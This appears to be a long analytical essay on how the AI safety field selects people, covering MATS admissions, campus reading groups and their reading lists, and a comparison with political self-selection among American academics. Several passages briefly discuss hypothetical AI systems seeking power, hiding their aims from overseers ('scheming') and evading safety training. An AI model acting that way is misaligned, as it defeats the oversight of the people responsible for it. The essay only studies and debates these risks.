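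These figures don't show how much the people who went into capabilities cared about the risk when MATS admitted them. If they cared as much as the other participants, stricter screening for concern would not have kept them out.

MATS would be useful to someone who only wanted a better job. In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, MATS's unsigned analysis of a 2025 alumni survey, 30 respondents credited the programme with strengthening their CV, almost as many as the 32 who credited it with improving their skills. A fellow from the January to March 2026 cohort writes in *The serious people are in War Mode* that being able to name MATS gave them opportunities that had been closed to them before. The fellow also suspects that the paid extension exists partly so that people who need to pay rent don't take the first capabilities job they find. If so, MATS keeps some influence over its graduates while they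 are choosing a job.

### Replies in favour of skill

One researcher in the exchange thought Lermen's priorities were out of date. Early on, the researcher argued, the field needed people who could assess rival alignment strategies. Now it is short of people who can execute experiments, because these need complicated training setups and most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out. The researcher added that someone with no technical skill is likely to have poorly grounded opinions anyway.

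Others replied that senior researchers have had long lists of untried projects for years, and that the field still lacks ideas likely to solve alignment. The two sides meant different things by a good idea. The researcher doubted that anyone would solve alignment outright, and was counting useful, manageable projects that together might be enough. Someone who expects progress to come from such projects should want more engineers, while someone who thinks most current projects miss the hard part of the problem should want people who can tell which ones do.

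A former fellow gave the example of an earlier MATS cohort in which between a third and half of the projects were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The former fellow thought the field would now be much worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into that one area who lacked the understanding to judge how useful it was. MATS later moved away from interpretability, though the former fellow wasn't sure why.

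The shortage of people to run experiments may not last. Lermen argued that AI systems could already do much of the implementation, which makes judgement about what to work on more valuable. For the same reason, Kidd thought the balance might shift back towards mentors who value strategic knowledge.

The researcher also argued that people can do good work on reducing extinction risk without believing in the risk. An engineer who is indifferent about extinction can still build excellent tools for alignment research, much as an accountant can do good work for a charity without sharing its aims. This is convincing for a single project, but MATS is choosing people for careers. If a fellow did good safety research for three months and then worked on capabilities at OpenAI for ten years, the research would offset little of the harm.

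Another reply was that mentors should choose, because they know what their projects need. Most of them want to run experiments, and MATS can influence the mix by choosing different mentors. Kidd said much the same to Habryka and called the emphasis on execution a feature. He also said that MATS had repeatedly offered strategy workshops and reading groups, which attracted less interest than its seminars.

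The researcher later conceded that mentors may be short-sighted because they want someone who will finish their current project. MATS could correct for this by weighing what candidates will do in the long run. The researcher thought this would sacrifice little skill, believing that MATS gets a hundred times as many applications as it has places, but in summer 2026 it received fewer than 20 applications per offer. That still leaves some room to select for concern about risk, though strictly requiring it would probably exclude some of the best engineers.

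A MATS mentor doubted that concern about extinction was the right thing to look for in technical researchers. The mentor wanted people who deeply wanted to understand how intelligence works, and thought that such concern was only sometimes a sign of that desire. Habryka then said that he had been thinking mainly about whom he would hire at Lightcone, and that he felt much less strongly about the field as a whole.

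### Why a better average might produce fewer outstanding people

Early cohorts may have varied more in quality. Lermen remembered more impressive people in 2023 than in 2025, but also more very incompetent ones. Another participant suggested that MATS used to select for engagement with an obscure subject and now selects for coding skill, and that this change raised average quality but reduced variation. If a few exceptional people account for most of a programme's impact, the early cohorts could have achieved more despite their lower average.

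Suppose, for example, that quality follows a bell curve and a score of 80 counts as exceptional. An early cohort with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 would have about 23 exceptional people per thousand. A later cohort with an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 10 would have about 6.

These numbers are invented, and the participant described the idea as mostly armchair reasoning. Even if the spread did shrink, engagement may not have been the cause. When MATS accepted a third of its applicants, it would have let in more weak ones whatever its selection criteria. The higher acceptance rate doesn't explain why there would also have been more people at the top, unless they were long-standing enthusiasts who have since been through the programme.

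### Lermen's proposals

Lermen wanted MATS to say on its website that AI could kill everyone. He hoped this would put off people who want a line on their CV before a doctorate or a well-paid job. It might, but it would also put off capable people who think extinction is unlikely but still worth preventing, if they took the warning as what everyone there believes. One participant warned that general audiences tend to laugh nervously at such talk. Another thought that very few people are convinced of the risk, skilled enough for MATS and not already committed elsewhere.

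He also wanted a measure of engagement beyond grades, coding and machine learning experience. His example was a fellow who had built a test of how AI models respond to users who show signs of psychosis. He suggested something like karma, the score that LessWrong users get from readers' votes, but harder to manipulate.

Counting an applicant's previous involvement in AI safety is a poor way to predict whether mentors will rank them. MATS found that the number of kinds of activity applicants listed was barely better than chance as a predictor (an AUC of 0.53), and years of involvement was only a little better (0.60). It suggested asking what applicants had built, published or contributed, which is close to what Lermen had in mind. This evidence is of limited use against his complaint, because he and Habryka think many mentors are looking for the wrong things.

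His most specific proposal was a test of basic alignment questions, which applicants would take without the internet or a language model. He gave four example questions.

The first question is why a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, could develop a drive for power. The usual answer is that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any task, so training that rewards success may also reward acquiring them. The question presupposes only that such a drive is possible, so a well-read sceptic could give this answer and add that a system trained on short, narrow tasks might never be in a position where seeking power helps.

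The second is about why training might give an AI strange and unpredictable preferences. Training shapes behaviour in the situations it covers, and very different preferences can produce the same behaviour in those situations. For example, if the exit is on the right in every training maze, a system might learn to go right rather than to look for the exit. A sceptic can accept all this and still think that people will usually notice such mistakes before they do much harm.

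Lermen's third question is why one would expect something smarter than us to be very dangerous, "or why not". An applicant could argue that a smarter system whose goals conflict with ours would probably prevail, or that intelligence doesn't supply a motive to harm anyone and people can limit what a system can do. Either could be a good answer, but an examiner who puts the risk at 90% may find it hard to give the second one full marks.

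The last question is why we should or shouldn't expect a sharp before and after, with only one critical attempt at alignment. The idea is that once an AI is powerful enough to take over, nobody can correct a failure, so methods tested only on weaker systems must work the first time. A sceptic might answer that capabilities will grow gradually, so failures in weaker systems will give warning and practice. Of all the questions, this one depends most on having read a particular group of writers, and someone who learned about AI safety elsewhere might not recognise the terms.

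A well-read sceptic could therefore pass all four, and none of them assumes that catastrophe is likely. That assumption is more likely to come from the person marking the answers. Lermen said he was pessimistic about anyone who had not yet thought about AI and concluded that it is existentially dangerous, and that it might be necessary to select for people who "already get it". An examiner who shared that attitude could read a good sceptical answer as a failure to understand. Asking every applicant to argue both sides, as Yale's effective altruism group did, would make this less likely.

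Understanding an argument, accepting it and caring about the outcome are also different things. A philosophy lecturer might explain all four arguments correctly, put the risk at 1% and find the subject merely interesting. A programmer might be frightened enough to give up her job but unable to say why training would make an AI seek power. The test would admit the lecturer and reject the programmer. It would also admit someone who understands the arguments, thinks catastrophe is 40% likely and takes a capabilities job for the money.

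Habryka's remark about half the fellows was about what they understood, while the argument from motivation depends on how much they care. One participant tried to connect the two by arguing that people who genuinely understood the case would be much less likely to work on capabilities at OpenAI. That may be true of many fellows, but Habryka himself named the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI as central examples of founders in AI safety. Someone can understand the danger, believe in it and care a great deal, and still conclude that careful people should build the technology first.

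The researcher who defended execution supported tests of value alignment in principle but thought these questions would be easy to game. A closed-book test stops applicants from looking up answers, but they could still memorise them the night before. An applicant who crammed would at least have learned the arguments, which would address part of Habryka's complaint but would not keep that person out of a capabilities job.

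### What MATS did in 2026

MATS's January 2026 recruiting post, *Applying to MATS*, describes the programme's purpose as reducing risks from unaligned AI, in much less blunt terms than Lermen wanted. It suggests that people who mainly want a credential should reconsider applying, and presents it as a good thing that some very capable people decide the programme isn't for them. MATS had also shortened the first application to one or two hours, though in 2023 it had treated a demanding application as a useful barrier.

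In the same application round, MATS introduced the question that asked applicants to rank AI risks, and some people connected with MATS wanted to go further. In its analysis of that question, MATS cites a memo in which Chris Ackerman argues for filtering more aggressively on commitment to AI safety. Planning for the autumn 2026 cohort included separate work on mission alignment.

How much a programme should filter at entry depends partly on whether it can create concern in people who arrive with little. Lermen doubted that a short course would be enough for someone who had never thought about the danger. The fellow who described the early 2026 cohort in *The serious people are in War Mode* was introduced to AI safety research through MATS. By the end, this fellow was "pretty sure things will be bad-by-default" and found that belief very motivating.

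## The view that outreach and reading groups keep the convinced and lose the doubters

Critics of the field think its most important filter operates before anyone applies to a fellowship. A student hears about AI risk from an enthusiast, joins that person's reading group and works through a reading list compiled by other enthusiasts. Organisers invite students who find the case strong to retreats and help them with applications, while those who find it weak stop coming and nobody records why. A fellowship such as MATS could then judge applicants purely on ability and still select fellows with high risk estimates, because few doubters would have applied.

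The critics also think the field loses some of the people it most needs. People who pick holes in an argument when they first hear it are harder to recruit than people who accept it straight away. This kind of filter selects people by their conclusions, and it can do so by driving away those who are very open to the arguments but want their objections answered first.

### How Ahmed and her colleagues describe the field

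Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues made the academic version of this criticism in a 2024 study in the journal First Monday. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, extinction and the far future have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

The team started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed four of the community's activities: online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes the study as an ethnography, a close observation of how a group behaves. The notice for a talk Ahmed gave at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, mentions a second project on how people in alignment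 work.

In an interview for *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how AI safety recruits people. 80,000 Hours told its readers that AI safety was important, tractable and neglected, and its job board showed them where to apply. Newcomers had often studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. On the forums, people posted research without peer review and quickly built on each other's work. Prize competitions can reach people who aren't looking for a career in the field, and entrants have to learn how the community defines a problem before they can win.

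The team mainly argues that recruiting and research reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that dangerous AI is close makes a safety career look urgent, and some people who choose that career go on to produce forecasts.

For *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed together with the editors of the journal issue. One editor, Jacob Metcalf, described a well-funded recruitment effort that creates "a funnel" into a very specific ideology and obscures other paths. Ahmed said that she and some colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a connection to effective altruism. She also said that some computer science professors used FTX money to get out of teaching for a term and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Newcomers who don't know where an idea or its funding comes from can't take the source into account.

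This is good evidence that the community recruits deliberately and teaches newcomers a common set of ideas. It is weaker evidence of a filter, because the team studied people who were involved, not people who had left. The books and forums could also produce agreement by changing people's minds. To know how much agreement they produce this way, researchers would need to compare the same people's beliefs before and after reading them.

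Not everyone who stays seems convinced, either. Ahmed found most of her interviewees very earnest, but not all of them believed in longtermism, the view that the far future should be a moral priority. Several people wearing effective altruism logos told her they simply liked the community.

The study appeared in an issue whose contributors helped review each other's work. Several of the papers had struggled to find a publisher. The editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of the computing community and to generalisations about people, and the editors thought those objections unfair. They may be right, but reviewers who shared less of the authors' outlook might have asked for figures on who leaves.

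### What campus organisers and their members saw

A former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group describes the filter more directly. Three months after he got involved, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat, where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem. He had no time to look up counterarguments and went home believing it. Several months later, after rereading some criticisms of effective altruism, he decided he had been duped. People at events had rewarded him for holding the belief, but they expected him to justify his doubts.

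That is a story of persuasion by social pressure, but he also described selection. In the last week of an introductory fellowship, he asked his five participants what they thought the most pressing problem was. Two said global health, one said climate change, and two said AI safety, though neither of those two had a background in AI. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three. AI safety was therefore the top priority for 40% of his group but for everyone he helped to go further. People can put AI safety first without having a high estimate of the risk, though the two views probably go together.

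He blamed himself, but he was also responding to organisers' idea of success. He once ran a retreat for students from four universities and felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced anyone to take effective altruism seriously, even though he thought the atmosphere was good. One person who replied to him pointed out that new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

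Funders face the same difficulty. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a funder's defence of such outreach, gives more detail from the 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the funder's team supported. University groups appeared on 25% of the lists and 80,000 Hours on 20%. These figures support the critics' belief that early outreach shapes the field. But they are an incomplete measure of the outreach's quality, because a group that drove away ten doubters for every recruit would look no worse in a survey of recruits.

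Another student, who had read about effective altruism for years before university, described how counting recruits could change whom organisers spend time on. Suppose one newcomer has met many persuasive people with strange ideas, so she suspends judgement and disputes the assumptions. Another feels aimless, would like someone to tell him what to do, and finds the case thrilling. An organiser who needs ten committed members by the summer will have more success recruiting the second. He may then become an organiser and recruit people who respond as he did.

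A friend of the same student joined an introductory fellowship elsewhere and criticised the basic arguments when the organisers invited him to. They thanked him but gave no answer that satisfied him, and spent the following weeks building on the claims he had disputed.

Such a response may come from ignorance rather than bad faith. Many organisers are not experts in machine learning and took up the work because they believe AI safety is important. A doctoral student who raises a technical objection may know far more about it than the facilitator, who can only note it and move on. An undergraduate with no objection has less reason to leave, so a group could lose the most expert newcomers in particular. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has remarked that few people can make a case for working on extinction risk from AI that he doesn't find obviously flawed. If so, an expert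 may leave because the facilitator's argument is bad, and never hear a better one.

Poor teaching can also keep people who ought to have doubts. In December 2022, an organiser drafted suggestions for improving outreach after noticing that participants skim the readings, get confused and accept the conclusion anyway. Facilitators might quote researchers' average estimate of the risk without mentioning how widely the estimates differ. The organiser's suggestions included reading during the meeting, asking someone to summarise the argument, and checking whether participants could argue strongly for or against it.

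Organisers rarely find out why a person didn't come back. Even if they ask, someone who found the group too zealous will probably give a vaguer, politer reason. The student who described the two newcomers listed five people, including the student, who had stayed away from effective altruism. One felt that she couldn't half-join, though she was still curious about AI. One thought the movement was a cult and had apparently never attended an event. One worked on a cause the movement supports but had never heard of any events in her city. The student disliked the group's forced friendliness and had heard alarming rumours about it. Only the friend with the unanswered criticism left over an argument, and none of the five stayed away because they thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely.

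Campus groups may lose people because of their temperament and the groups' manners at least as much as because of their risk estimates. The former president of the Columbia group also suspected that he was overestimating the facilitators' influence, and that the people who became most involved already had a matching outlook when they arrived. Not every group loses its doubters. Organisers at the University of British Columbia reported that members who cared most about extinction were in the minority. Within effective altruism, one commenter said that most researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute were rather sceptical of extinction risk from AI.

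### One reading list

The charge that reading lists are one-sided is easier to check, because MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) publishes the readings for its introductory group. Objections would fit naturally in its week on threat models, which covers how AI could cause a catastrophe. MAIA's *Week 4*, apparently from the spring 2026 course, lists 24 readings for that week (five core, seven recommended and 12 further). Going by their titles, none argues that catastrophic risk is low.

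The core list begins with two theoretical claims. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The second is instrumental convergence, the idea that many goals lead to the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources. Next are the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk and its overview of catastrophic risks, and the list ends with *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*.

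The optional readings are a little more varied. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI assesses the argument premise by premise and puts the risk at about 5% by 2070, far lower than some other writers on the list would. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. The closest to a sceptical reading is a 2024 RAND report on biological attacks. RAND had teams plan attacks with and without the language models of the time, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The report is listed last among the further readings, where few newcomers are likely to reach it.

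The course's stated objectives also lean one way. By the end of the fourth week, participants should be able to explain the two theses and why they are central to concern about advanced AI, but the objectives don't include giving the best reply to either. MAIA's *Week 2* asks participants to evaluate how current training methods somewhat improve alignment while leaving important gaps, and its *Week 3* asks them to assess why standard safety training may fail to detect or remove deception. Both tasks require thought, but their wording indicates the expected answer.

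None of the eight weekly topics that MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) lists for summer 2026 is devoted to objections to the case for catastrophic risk, though the group does teach disagreement on other questions. *Week 1* covers the main arguments for acceleration and for slowdown. In *Week 6*, participants learn to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI, and one recommended essay opposes almost every theory of how interpretability could help. The objections to interpretability concern a possible remedy for AI risk, so a student who found them all convincing would probably come away more worried about AI.

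BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* has a somewhat different mix of readings. One is an essay about finding a "dynamist" vision for safe superhuman AI, which favours experiment and adaptation over central control. The optional readings include *The Intelligence Age*, an optimistic essay by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Neither essay really argues that the danger is small.

One defence of such lists is that people must understand a case before they can criticise it. A course on climate change doesn't normally spend a third of its time on people who deny the problem. But AI researchers lack the broad agreement about the danger that climate scientists have. Even one core reading by serious sceptics would show newcomers that informed people disagree. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, expect AI to spread much as other technologies have.

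Organisers also reply that participants debate the arguments during the discussions. BlueDot Impact pairs two to three hours of weekly reading with a two-hour discussion, so participants have plenty of time to object. Whether a good objection gets a good answer depends on the facilitator and the other participants. One participant in an early AGI Safety Fundamentals course wished it had included more counterarguments, and had heard that a group at Stanford had added some.

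*A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* sincerely invites criticism but measures success in a way that discourages it. It welcomes people with "clever objections to our arguments", yet it treats the first stage of outreach as successful only to the extent that people engage further, so a doubter who makes one excellent objection and returns to her own field would not count as a success.

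### Whether the arguments are selected too

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thought that selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on, as well as who stays to hear them. If a hundred people are paid to think about how AI could go wrong and two are paid to look for mistakes in their reasoning, the case for catastrophe will become much more polished than the case against it, whichever is true. A newcomer who compares them will find the case for catastrophe more impressive. This adds to the effect of doubters dropping out, which the economist Philip Trammell has modelled as a repeated process.

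Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, found the point trivial. He replied that every widespread claim has passed through some selection unrelated to its truth. He argued that people have debated AI risk for decades and both sides have plenty of advocates, so a reader can find the neglected arguments with a few more minutes of searching and judge them on their merits. He rejected the idea that selection should keep a reader uncertain no matter how strong the arguments look.

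Bensinger is right that a selected argument can still be sound, and that checking it is better than speculating about who believes it. His reply works best for people with the time and knowledge to check. A first-year student at a retreat has neither, and a minister who hears that most people in AI safety are very worried will probably treat their agreement as evidence. Searching for objections also finds only the ones somebody has written down. The student who listed five people who stayed away knew critics of effective altruism who wouldn't write up their criticisms even if they were paid, because nobody had listened to them early on and they no longer cared enough.

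*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of practice that would make Bensinger's kind of checking easier. Researchers would have to document their work and share it publicly, so outsiders could challenge a claim without trusting the people who made it. This would help more with experiments than with arguments about future systems, where there may be nothing yet to replicate.

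### What happens after people enter

Someone who had mixed with AI safety people for several years described on the EA Forum how selection could reinforce itself. People who expect AGI soon, and can vividly imagine it taking over, feel more urgency and are more likely to join. Some become senior, set research agendas and influence grants, and newcomers then adopt their outlook. Insiders start conversations by asking which "threat model" a project addresses, and a person with a different outlook may reject the question. Insiders may also assume that anyone who disagrees hasn't engaged with the arguments.

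The writer admitted that this was based on impressions. A commenter from the wider AI safety community reported hearing many cautious statements from people who thought only that catastrophe was likely enough to be worth working on, and who also worried about war, pandemics and inequality. The writer agreed that the description applied only to people in AI safety who were part of effective altruism.

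Transformer reported similarly close ties in the field's funding and friendships. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, had given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024. In the Bay Area, researchers, their funders and employees of AI companies often know each other, and some live together or date. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet". A doubter who left a reading group in week three is likely to be a stranger to the people hiring, however good her work has become.

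Working within a small circle is faster, which matters especially to people who think they have only a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months, about the fastest a conference can publish a paper, was like three years elsewhere. But a small circle can also let a few ideas spread without much scrutiny. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders.

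Transformer also cites a paper on AI "scheming", in which a system hides its aims from the people overseeing it. The paper warns that researchers who are already worried may over-interpret signs of scheming, much as some scientists once over-interpreted the signing of apes. It still treats scheming as a serious risk. This criticism, like that of Hendrycks, suggests that people in the field can continue to dispute evidence and methods even if few of them think the whole problem is imaginary.

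AI companies sometimes select arguments that favour optimism. Former OpenAI employees told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. So Sempere's concern about which arguments get through also applies to reassuring arguments, at least where a company controls publication.

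### The forecasts that came true

People who expected rapid AI progress have forecast its speed well, although the EA Forum critic treated the expectation of AGI within a few years as part of a closed worldview. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025, sooner than most participants had expected. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, were further off than AI experts.

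Losing doubters can make a group more accurate on questions where the doubters are wrong. For example, if someone left a reading group in 2023 because its forecasts of AI progress seemed absurd, the people who stayed were probably closer to the truth on that point.

These results confirm beliefs about how fast AI would progress, but they don't confirm that it will lead to catastrophe. Faster progress is a reason to worry somewhat more, because it leaves less time to make AI safe. But someone could have predicted the Olympiad result exactly and still expected people to keep control of the systems that achieved it.

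## The view that people select themselves, as in the politics of academia

The fourth view is that most people with low risk estimates never come to a meeting, so organisers have no chance to lose them, and reading groups and fellowships have little influence on what the field believes. A student who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction ignores the campus group's poster. On this view, if MATS chose its fellows by lottery from its applicants, they would still be far more worried about AI than the average programmer.

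People who select themselves out like this are hard to study, because they appear in no list of rejections or dropouts. Social scientists have searched for them most in American universities, where professors lean to the left. *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Siddiqi, 2026) reviews 24 studies, nearly all of which found that lean. In a 2016–17 survey of more than 20,000 faculty, about 60% called themselves liberal or far left, 28% middle of the road and 12% conservative. About a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, which in the United States means left of centre. The ratio of liberal to conservative faculty ranges from 2:1 to 82:1 across the studies, and the most rigorous ones tend to give the smaller figures.

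The political lean of academia could come from biased hiring, from university life changing people's minds, or from who wants to be a professor in the first place.

### How an occupation acquires a political reputation

The sociologist Neil Gross favours the last explanation and compares academia with nursing. According to Econlib (2010), fewer than 6% of American nurses were men when he made the comparison, and he thought the main reason was that most people consider nursing a woman's career. Gross and his co-author Ethan Fosse argue that academic work has become "politically typed" in a similar way.

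In their account, some young people already have a strong political identity when they start to think about work, and a rough idea of what sort of person does which job. Most committed conservatives never think of becoming professors, just as most committed liberals never think of joining the police. The conservatives haven't compared academia with other careers and turned it down. Gross told UBC News, in *A Q and A with Prof. Neil Gross on universities* (2013), that an academic career wouldn't have been on his own "radar screen" in the same way if he had come from a conservative family.

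The theory also predicts differences between disciplines. Sociologists came to define their field as the study of race, class and gender inequality, which liberals especially care about, so sociology should draw more liberal applicants than mechanical engineering does.

A reputation like this can reinforce itself. Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2014), in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, point out that people are attracted to others like themselves, so a field that leans one way appeals more to people who lean the same way. Others may stay out because they correctly expect not to fit in. A small lean could become a large one without anybody rejecting an applicant.

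This might help explain what happened in academic psychology. In *It's finally out*, a summary of the same paper, which he co-wrote, Haidt (2015) reports that liberals outnumbered conservatives by four to one or less before the 1990s and, two decades later, by about twelve to one. A constant tendency for liberals to enjoy research more could explain a steady lean but not such a steep rise. A reputation that builds on itself could explain the rise, but so could growing hostility to conservatives, and Haidt also mentions the retirement of an older generation.

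### How much of the gap Gross and Fosse explained

In *Why are professors liberal?*, Gross and Fosse (2012) pooled results from 1974 to 2008 from the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. The sample included 326 professors, who placed themselves at an average of 4.45 on a seven-point political scale, fairly close to the midpoint of 4.

Gross and Fosse wanted to know how much of the gap between professors and other Americans came from characteristics that professors often have but that other people can have too. They used a technique called the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which labour economists developed to study pay gaps. In its simplest form, the calculation for each characteristic is:

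explained part of the gap = (professors' average − other people's average) × the characteristic's link with liberalism

Suppose that 90% of professors and 10% of other people have a graduate degree, and that people with one are half a point more liberal than people without one. The degree then accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points of the gap. The total explained is the sum of these amounts for all the characteristics.

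Inside Higher Ed reported that the total was 43% in an earlier version of the paper. Most of it came from four differences. Professors were more likely to have advanced degrees, to earn little for their level of education, to tolerate controversial ideas, and to be Jewish, non-religious or in a faith other than conservative Protestantism. Growing up in a city and having fewer children contributed less.

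The 43% is the share of the gap associated with those characteristics. It doesn't measure how much self-selection explains, because the calculation doesn't show how people with those characteristics became professors. An admissions committee biased toward secular applicants would produce some of the same pattern. Tolerance of controversial ideas is also hard to use as an explanation, since it may be part of what makes people call themselves liberal. Sen (2010), in *why academics are so liberal*, noted that some other factor could explain both the characteristics and the politics.

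Gross and Fosse proposed the theory of political typing largely because so much of the gap remained unexplained. They acknowledged that their data could not test the theory directly.

### Students who plan to take a doctorate

The political scientists Matthew Woessner and April Kelly-Woessner studied the earlier point at which students decide whether to aim for a doctorate. In their paper "Left Pipeline", which Good Authority describes, they found that liberals' personal priorities suited doctoral study better. Liberal undergraduates more often did research with their professors, and they outnumbered conservatives two to one in the social sciences and humanities. Conservative students cared more about financial security and, according to Inside Higher Ed's *The Conservative Pipeline Problem*, about raising a family. Ability doesn't seem to explain the difference, because liberal and conservative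 students report nearly identical grades, according to *Diversifying the Academy*.

The finding about students' plans is more convincing than the claim that their priorities explain those plans. In the 2004 student survey that the couple used, liberals and conservatives differed by only a tenth of a point on a four-point scale in how much they wanted to be well off, and moderates wanted it most. A professor also has to agree to do research with a student, so some of what looks like students' preference could be faculty choosing assistants they get on with.

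Fosse, Gross and Jeremy Freese had better data for working out what came first. They used Add Health, which has followed a large group of Americans since adolescence, to compare people's politics at 18 to 26 with what they were doing at 24 to 32. According to Inside Higher Ed, 49% of those seeking a doctorate were liberal and 18% were conservative, compared with 35% and 23% of the whole pool. A liberal was therefore about 1.8 times as likely as a conservative to be working towards a doctorate.

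Materialism and early marriage were unrelated to staying away from doctoral study, which counts against the Woessners' explanation. Graduate school also did not seem to convert many people. According to the National Association of Scholars' *Unnatural Selection*, 36% of those who attended became more liberal and 23% more conservative, a modest net movement, and a significant share of people who never attended also moved left.

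Fosse and his colleagues concluded that universities could fill their vacancies at random from the pool of graduate students and the faculty would still lean clearly left. That seems right, but it would lean less than the real faculty does. Liberal doctoral students outnumbered conservatives by a little under three to one, while the ratio among faculty in the 2016–17 survey was five to one. This comparison is rough, because the surveys differ in several ways and professors are older than students, but part of the lean could develop after people enter graduate school.

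### The e-mails to graduate directors

To test for bias directly, Fosse, Gross and Joseph Ma posed as undergraduates and e-mailed the directors of doctoral programmes in top departments of sociology, political science, economics, history and English. The e-mails asked about applying and described similar academic records. Some also mentioned a few intense months of work on Barack Obama's or John McCain's presidential campaign. Observers with a range of political views rated the replies for speed, information, warmth and enthusiasm.

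The Obama supporters got slightly more replies, and slightly sooner, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers argued that people answer such e-mails quickly and without much thought, so any automatic prejudice should show in the replies.

Peter Wood, in *A Flawed Experiment*, accepted the result but called it "essentially worthless". Wood was president of the National Association of Scholars, a group critical of liberal bias in universities. His main objections were that few American conservatives regarded McCain as one of them, and that graduate directors have no reason to turn away a qualified stranger who is only asking for information. He argued that any bias would show when a committee chooses between applicants. The researchers had admitted both limits, and said they might have found more bias if the student had worked for George W. Bush or planned research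 on conservative themes.

Wood goes too far, because a warm reply might affect whether a student applies. But the experiment tested politeness more than admission. If MATS sent a friendly reply to someone who wrote that AI risk is exaggerated, the reply wouldn't show how mentors would rank that person's application.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Audit experiments & bias detection* describes an e-mail study of four-year colleges that found no direct evidence of political bias, except in the case of Black enquirers who mentioned politics. In another experiment, admissions staff gave better treatment to enquirers who stated their pronouns. The economists who ran it interpreted this as a preference for progressive people, according to *College Admissions Officers Use Pronouns to Give Preferences to Liberals, Study Finds*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative advocacy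 group.

### Evidence that gatekeepers matter too

Some academics say they would discriminate against conservatives. Inbar and Lammers (2012), in *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*, invited 1,939 people on a professional society's mailing list to take two surveys, and 292 answered the second. Respondents rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much") how much a conservative outlook would count against a colleague or a piece of work. The table gives the share who chose 4 ("somewhat") or higher, first for themselves and then for what they expected of others in their department.

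| Decision | Self | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting someone to a symposium | 14.0% | 29.6% |
| Reviewing a paper | 18.6% | 34.2% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| Choosing between equally qualified job candidates | 37.5% | 44.1% |

More liberal respondents were more willing to discriminate, and the correlation was strongest for hiring (0.44). Only about 15% of those invited took part, and the cases were hypothetical. But Inbar and Lammers think the true figures are probably higher, because most people would be embarrassed to admit to discrimination. The hiring figure is especially hard to explain away, because the question described the candidates as equally qualified.

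Alex Tahk, a political methodologist who directs a public leadership centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, improved on this in a recent survey of faculty there by randomly varying the opinion that an imaginary job applicant expressed. The College Fix's *Nearly half UW-Madison faculty 'less likely' to hire conservative applicants* reports that 45% would be less likely to hire someone who favoured deporting illegal immigrants, compared with 7% for someone who favoured a path to citizenship. For applicants who opposed or supported abortion, the figures were 29% and 3%. If a committee found it odd for an applicant to volunteer views on abortion, that would affect both versions equally.

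The writer John K. Wilson objected that left-wing faculty might have boycotted a survey from a centre named after a Republican governor. Tahk replied that the people most willing to discriminate against conservatives would then be missing from the results, so the real difference would be larger than the survey found. This assumes that the boycotters are the people most willing to discriminate, which is plausible but not certain.

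Tahk considers bias and self-selection compatible and does not say how much each contributes. In his survey, 9% of the Madison faculty call themselves conservative, compared with 12% of Americans who hold a doctorate and, by the figure Haidt used in 2011, about 40% of Americans in general. Even if biased hiring caused the whole drop from 12% to 9%, the much larger drop from about 40% to 12% came before hiring. Some conservatives may have left graduate school because of how people treated them, which is neither a free choice nor a rejection.

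Duarte and colleagues attribute the shortage of conservatives in social psychology to self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination. They describe students who heard speakers mock conservatives from the podium, and one who gave up on becoming a professor and took a job in industry. Gross counts such cases as self-selection, since nobody excluded these people. Wood argues that faculty who make a field unwelcoming share responsibility for who stays away. Both descriptions are accurate, so a count of rejected applications could never settle the argument.

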